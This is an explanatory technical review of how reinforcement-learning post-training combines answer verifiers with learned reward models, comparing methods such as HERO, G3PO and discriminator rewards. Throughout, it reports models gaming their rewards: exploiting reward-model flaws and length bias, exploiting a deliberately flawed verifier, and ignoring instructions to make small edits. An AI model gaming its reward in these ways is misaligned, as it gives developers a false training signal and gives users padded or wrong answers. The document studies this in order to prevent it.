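The reward model's errors are more dangerous in training, because the language model can learn to write answers that exploit them. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, but accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) introduced a flaw by adding half a standard deviation to the reward for any answer containing the word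 "absolutely". Within 100 steps, the share of answers containing it rose from 3% or less to about 95%.

### Separate rewards for separate prompts

The simplest combination never applies both signals to the same answer. If v is the verifier's verdict and r is the reward model's score, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = v(x, y) if x has a checkable answer, and r(x, y) otherwise

Laboratories describe variants of this in their reports. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes verifiers for logic, code, science and instruction following. For other prompts, it describes a reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail reward for maths, the fraction of tests passed for code, and other criteria for general tasks. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only verifiers in this stage, because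 a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training data. This avoided a separate reward model, whose noise could have dominated training.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the combination of verifiers and human preferences on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model with DPO on answers it had just generated, pairing a correct answer with a wrong one for each maths prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest reward-model scores for each chat prompt. DPO uses only which answer in a pair is better, so it didn't matter that the two rewards had different scales.

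| Training | MATH500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Both in the same batches | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |

Training on a mix of maths and chat did almost as well on maths as training on maths alone, and better on chat than training on chat alone. Training on chat last erased all the model's gains in maths. The models trained on maths and chat in sequence scored highest on chat, but they also had an extra round of training. In the chat runs, the models exploited the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher, so the researchers used a length-adjusted score to choose which version of each model to keep.

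### Does training on one kind of prompt help with the other?

Training runs that use different rewards usually use different prompts too, so it is hard to tell which causes a difference in results. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts per run, with the same learning algorithm each time. The table includes AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark scored by an AI judge.

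| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half maths with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Maths with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
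| Chat with reward model, then maths with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training on chat prompts improved maths about as much as training on maths did, although the reward model had no access to reference answers. Training on maths transferred much less to chat. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, drawn from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

This seems to contradict Lanchantin and colleagues, whose chat training lowered their model's MATH500 score by 12 points. The starting models may explain the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues used a model that had already been through its developer's full training, while Yin and colleagues used a base model, whose existing abilities almost any reinforcement learning could bring out. The reward models also differed, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that a weaker reward model lowered scores on benchmarks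 other than chat.

In the mixed runs, using the verifier instead of the reward model for the maths half of the prompts raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. MATH500 has only 500 problems, so the maths gain could easily be chance. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's zeros and ones. The choice of divisor affects how strongly each half of the prompts influences training, which it would not do in DPO.

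Sequential training with the verifier first gave the best maths score, but each sequential run had twice as much training as a mixed one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also used verifiable rewards first and left preference learning to the final stages, to improve the model's language skills. Lanchantin and colleagues' results show that this order can undo progress in maths, so the order needs checking for each model.

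### Adding the two signals

Two correct answers to the same problem can differ in clarity, so a developer may want to apply both signals to one answer. The obvious way is a weighted sum:

R = αv + (1 − α)p

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the reward model's score, and α is the weight on correctness. Many developers then train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program calculates an advantage for each one:

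A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. A is correct and clear, B is correct but muddled, C is wrong but very well explained, and D is wrong and muddled. Each of the last four columns of the table gives the answers' advantages under a different rule. The last two rules, HERO and G3PO, are explained below.

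| Answer | v | p | Sum, α = 0.3 | Sum, α = 0.8 | HERO | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | −0.42 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.42 | −0.70 | −0.68 | −0.67 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | −1.15 | −1.01 | −1.02 | −2.00 |

With α = 0.3, the rewards are 0.86, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.14, so the wrong answer C gets a higher reward than the correct answer B. Training then makes C more likely and B less likely. A lexicographic rule, which compares correctness first and uses p only to break ties, ranks B above C.

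A weighted sum scores every correct answer above every incorrect one only if α is larger than (1 − α) times the range of p. For scores between 0 and 1, any α above 0.5 is enough. But many reward models have no fixed range. If scores can rise above 40, as in Tao and colleagues' experiment, a weight that is large enough at the start of training may later be too small.

A sum can also hide which check an answer passed. If both signals are pass-or-fail and have equal weight, an answer that passes only the first gets the same reward as one that passes only the second. *GDPO* (2026) addresses this by normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them. This also removes the difference in scale, but a wrong answer can still score higher than a correct one. In the example, the correct answer, B, gets −0.11 and the wrong answer, C, gets 0.11.

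In Tao and colleagues' tests, even the best weighted sum of the two signals did only slightly better than the verifier alone. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, the best sum scored 58.7 on easily checked problems and 61.4 on a hard-to-verify set, compared with 58.3 and 61.0 for the verifier alone.

Adding signals together can still be useful when they cover different requirements. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a score for specific criteria, a score for overall quality and programs that check explicit constraints. Including the programs improved results on a test of instruction following, where a reward model can easily miss a violated constraint.

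### Keeping the reward model's scores within bounds

Tao and colleagues' own method, Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), uses the verifier to divide the answers to each prompt into accepted and rejected groups. It then rescales the reward model's scores within each group:

s = (r − lowest r in the group) / (highest r in the group − lowest r in the group)

R = 1 − b + 2bs if the verifier accepts the answer, and R = −a + 2as if it rejects it

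The researchers set a and b to 0.05 or 0.1. With 0.1, accepted answers have rewards between 0.9 and 1.1 and rejected ones between −0.1 and 0.1, so the reward model can never raise a rejected answer's reward above an accepted answer's.

HERO also helps when the verifier gives every answer to a prompt the same verdict. With the verifier alone, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. HERO still ranks the answers by their reward model scores, and it gives more weight to prompts on which those scores vary widely.

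The table shows average accuracy on two hard-to-verify test sets for a model with 4 billion parameters. Each training set had 2,000 problems.

| Reward | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 54.6 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Rule-based verifier only | 57.1 | 54.2 | 58.9 |
| First model-based verifier | 58.4 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
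| Second model-based verifier | 62.5 | 54.5 | 63.3 |
| HERO | 66.3 | 56.5 | 64.1 |

HERO came first in every column, but its lead in the middle one is small. The test sets have 250 and about 750 problems, so a 2-point difference could be due to chance. The name of that column's training set also doesn't quite fit, because the researchers chose problems on which a model's answer had failed the verifier, and some of those answers must have been wrong.

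Ranking the rejected answers was more useful than ranking the accepted ones. Adding reward-model scores only to the rejected group raised accuracy on a hard-to-verify test from 62.2 to 68.4. This makes sense if many rejected answers are correct, since the reward model can then rank them above the wrong ones.

These results reveal little about human taste, because the reward model in HERO was trained on answers that a program could check, so its scores mostly estimate correctness. The results show that a smooth but fallible estimate of correctness can help a strict verifier, but they don't show that preferences improve reasoning.

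### Ranking by correctness, then by preference

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, discard the size of the scores altogether. Answer i ranks above answer j if

v_i > v_j, or v_i = v_j and p_i > p_j

With G answers in the group, the advantage depends only on the rank:

A_i = 2 − 4(rank_i − 1)/(G − 1)

Answers that tie on both signals each receive the average of their ranks. The scores p come from process reward models, which evaluate the reasoning steps as well as the conclusion.

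A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.1% on seven maths benchmarks when trained with G3PO, compared with 37.4% when trained with GRPO using the verifier alone. On four medical benchmarks, the averages were 65.2% with G3PO and 62.7% with GRPO. The next table compares ways of combining the same two signals on the maths benchmarks.

| Combination | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, α = 0.2 | 36.0% |
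| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.8 | 39.5% |
| Separate normalisation, as in GDPO | 37.6% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from giving the verifier strict priority. Their own condition for weighted sums casts doubt on this. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as the reported averages suggest, a weight of 0.8 also keeps every correct answer above every wrong one. The remaining 2.6 points would then need another explanation, such as the even spacing of the ranks. They could also be due to chance, since the maths results come from a single training run.

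Training can discourage a correct answer even if it ranks all correct answers above incorrect ones. If seven of eight answers are correct, G3PO gives the lowest-ranked correct answer an advantage of −1.43, so the model becomes less likely to write it. With the verifier alone, all seven would each get an advantage of 0.35. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that weighted sums can also give a correct answer a negative advantage.

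The lexicographic rule limits the damage from an exploited reward model but doesn't prevent the exploitation. Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times the usual period and compared G3PO with a plain sum.

| Method | Training | Accuracy | Average score p | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Usual | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| Sum | Three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
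| G3PO | Usual | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

Under both methods, scores and answer length rose while accuracy fell slightly. A rule that protects correctness does not prevent correct answers from being needlessly long.

### Learning the second signal from demonstrations

The design closest to inverse reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a discriminator. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train this network to distinguish human answers from the model's own, as in adversarial imitation, and multiply its output by the verifier's verdict:

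R = v × D

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. A wrong answer gets zero reward, however human it looks. The discriminator learns from demonstrations how to judge answers, but it does not learn a fixed reward function, because D depends on the current model.

In a test on repairing faulty programs, a model trained on the verifier alone produced correct programs, but often by rewriting the originals from scratch, even though the prompt asked for small changes. Training with the discriminator raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the verifier alone, and the edits were about as small as human ones.

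Demonstrations can also compensate for a verifier that accepts wrong answers. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier, training on the verifier alone taught the model to exploit the flaw. With the discriminator added, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The product can't correct for a verifier that rejects correct answers, because those answers still earn zero.

### What if the verifier is wrong?

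G3PO treats every verdict as certain. If answer C in the example were correct but in a format that the verifier didn't recognise, G3PO and HERO would still rank it below B. The sum with α = 0.3 would rank it above B, because the reward model's high score outweighs the mistaken verdict. This weight therefore helps when the verifier is unreliable, although it was harmful when the verifier was accurate.

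A better verifier reduces the problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared answer-matching programs with language models as verifiers, and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. StepFun's developers measured an average gain of 2% from using model-based verifiers for science and maths. But a language-model verifier can accept wrong answers, which the model in training can exploit.

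None of these formulas uses the verifier's error rates, although developers can measure them. In Tao and colleagues' tests, an answer accepted by the more flexible program was almost certainly correct, while a rejected answer still had a 25% chance of being correct. A statistical model would weight the two verdicts differently, giving the reward model's score more influence after a rejection, much as a learner with several human sources needs a separate reliability for each.

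### What putting correctness first assumes

If correctness has strict priority, no improvement in clarity, tone or safety can make up for any loss of it. Applied to whole policies, this rule would favour a model that is right 60.1% of the time and unreadable over one that is right 60.0% of the time and perfectly clear. No ordinary reward function has this property, because it would have to make correctness infinitely more valuable than everything else.

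The methods above don't go that far, because training averages advantages over many answers, so they implicitly trade correctness against the learned score. In the example, HERO's advantage rises by 1.36 from the wrong answer C to the correct but muddled B, and by only 0.34 from B to the clear answer A. In G3PO both steps raise the advantage by 1.33, so making a correct answer clearer counts as much as making a wrong one correct. Although G3PO ranks answers by correctness first, it gives the learned score much more influence than HERO.

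These studies don't test whether people would accept either exchange rate. For a sum in a tax return, most people would probably want correctness first. A programmer might prefer a readable program that fails one rare test to an unreadable one that passes them all. Comparisons between correct but muddled answers and clear but flawed ones would show which kind people prefer, and asking people to put a price on each answer could show by how much.

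Some newer methods avoid a strict order of priorities. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work that uses thresholds, so a lower-priority goal can take over once the first is good enough. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses several verifiers to put answers in a partial order. In a Pareto ranking, one answer is above another only if it is at least as good on every check and better on at least one. If one program passes more tests and the other runs faster, the ranking leaves them unordered. Training then raises the total probability of all complete rankings that fit the partial order, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much speed a passed test is worth.
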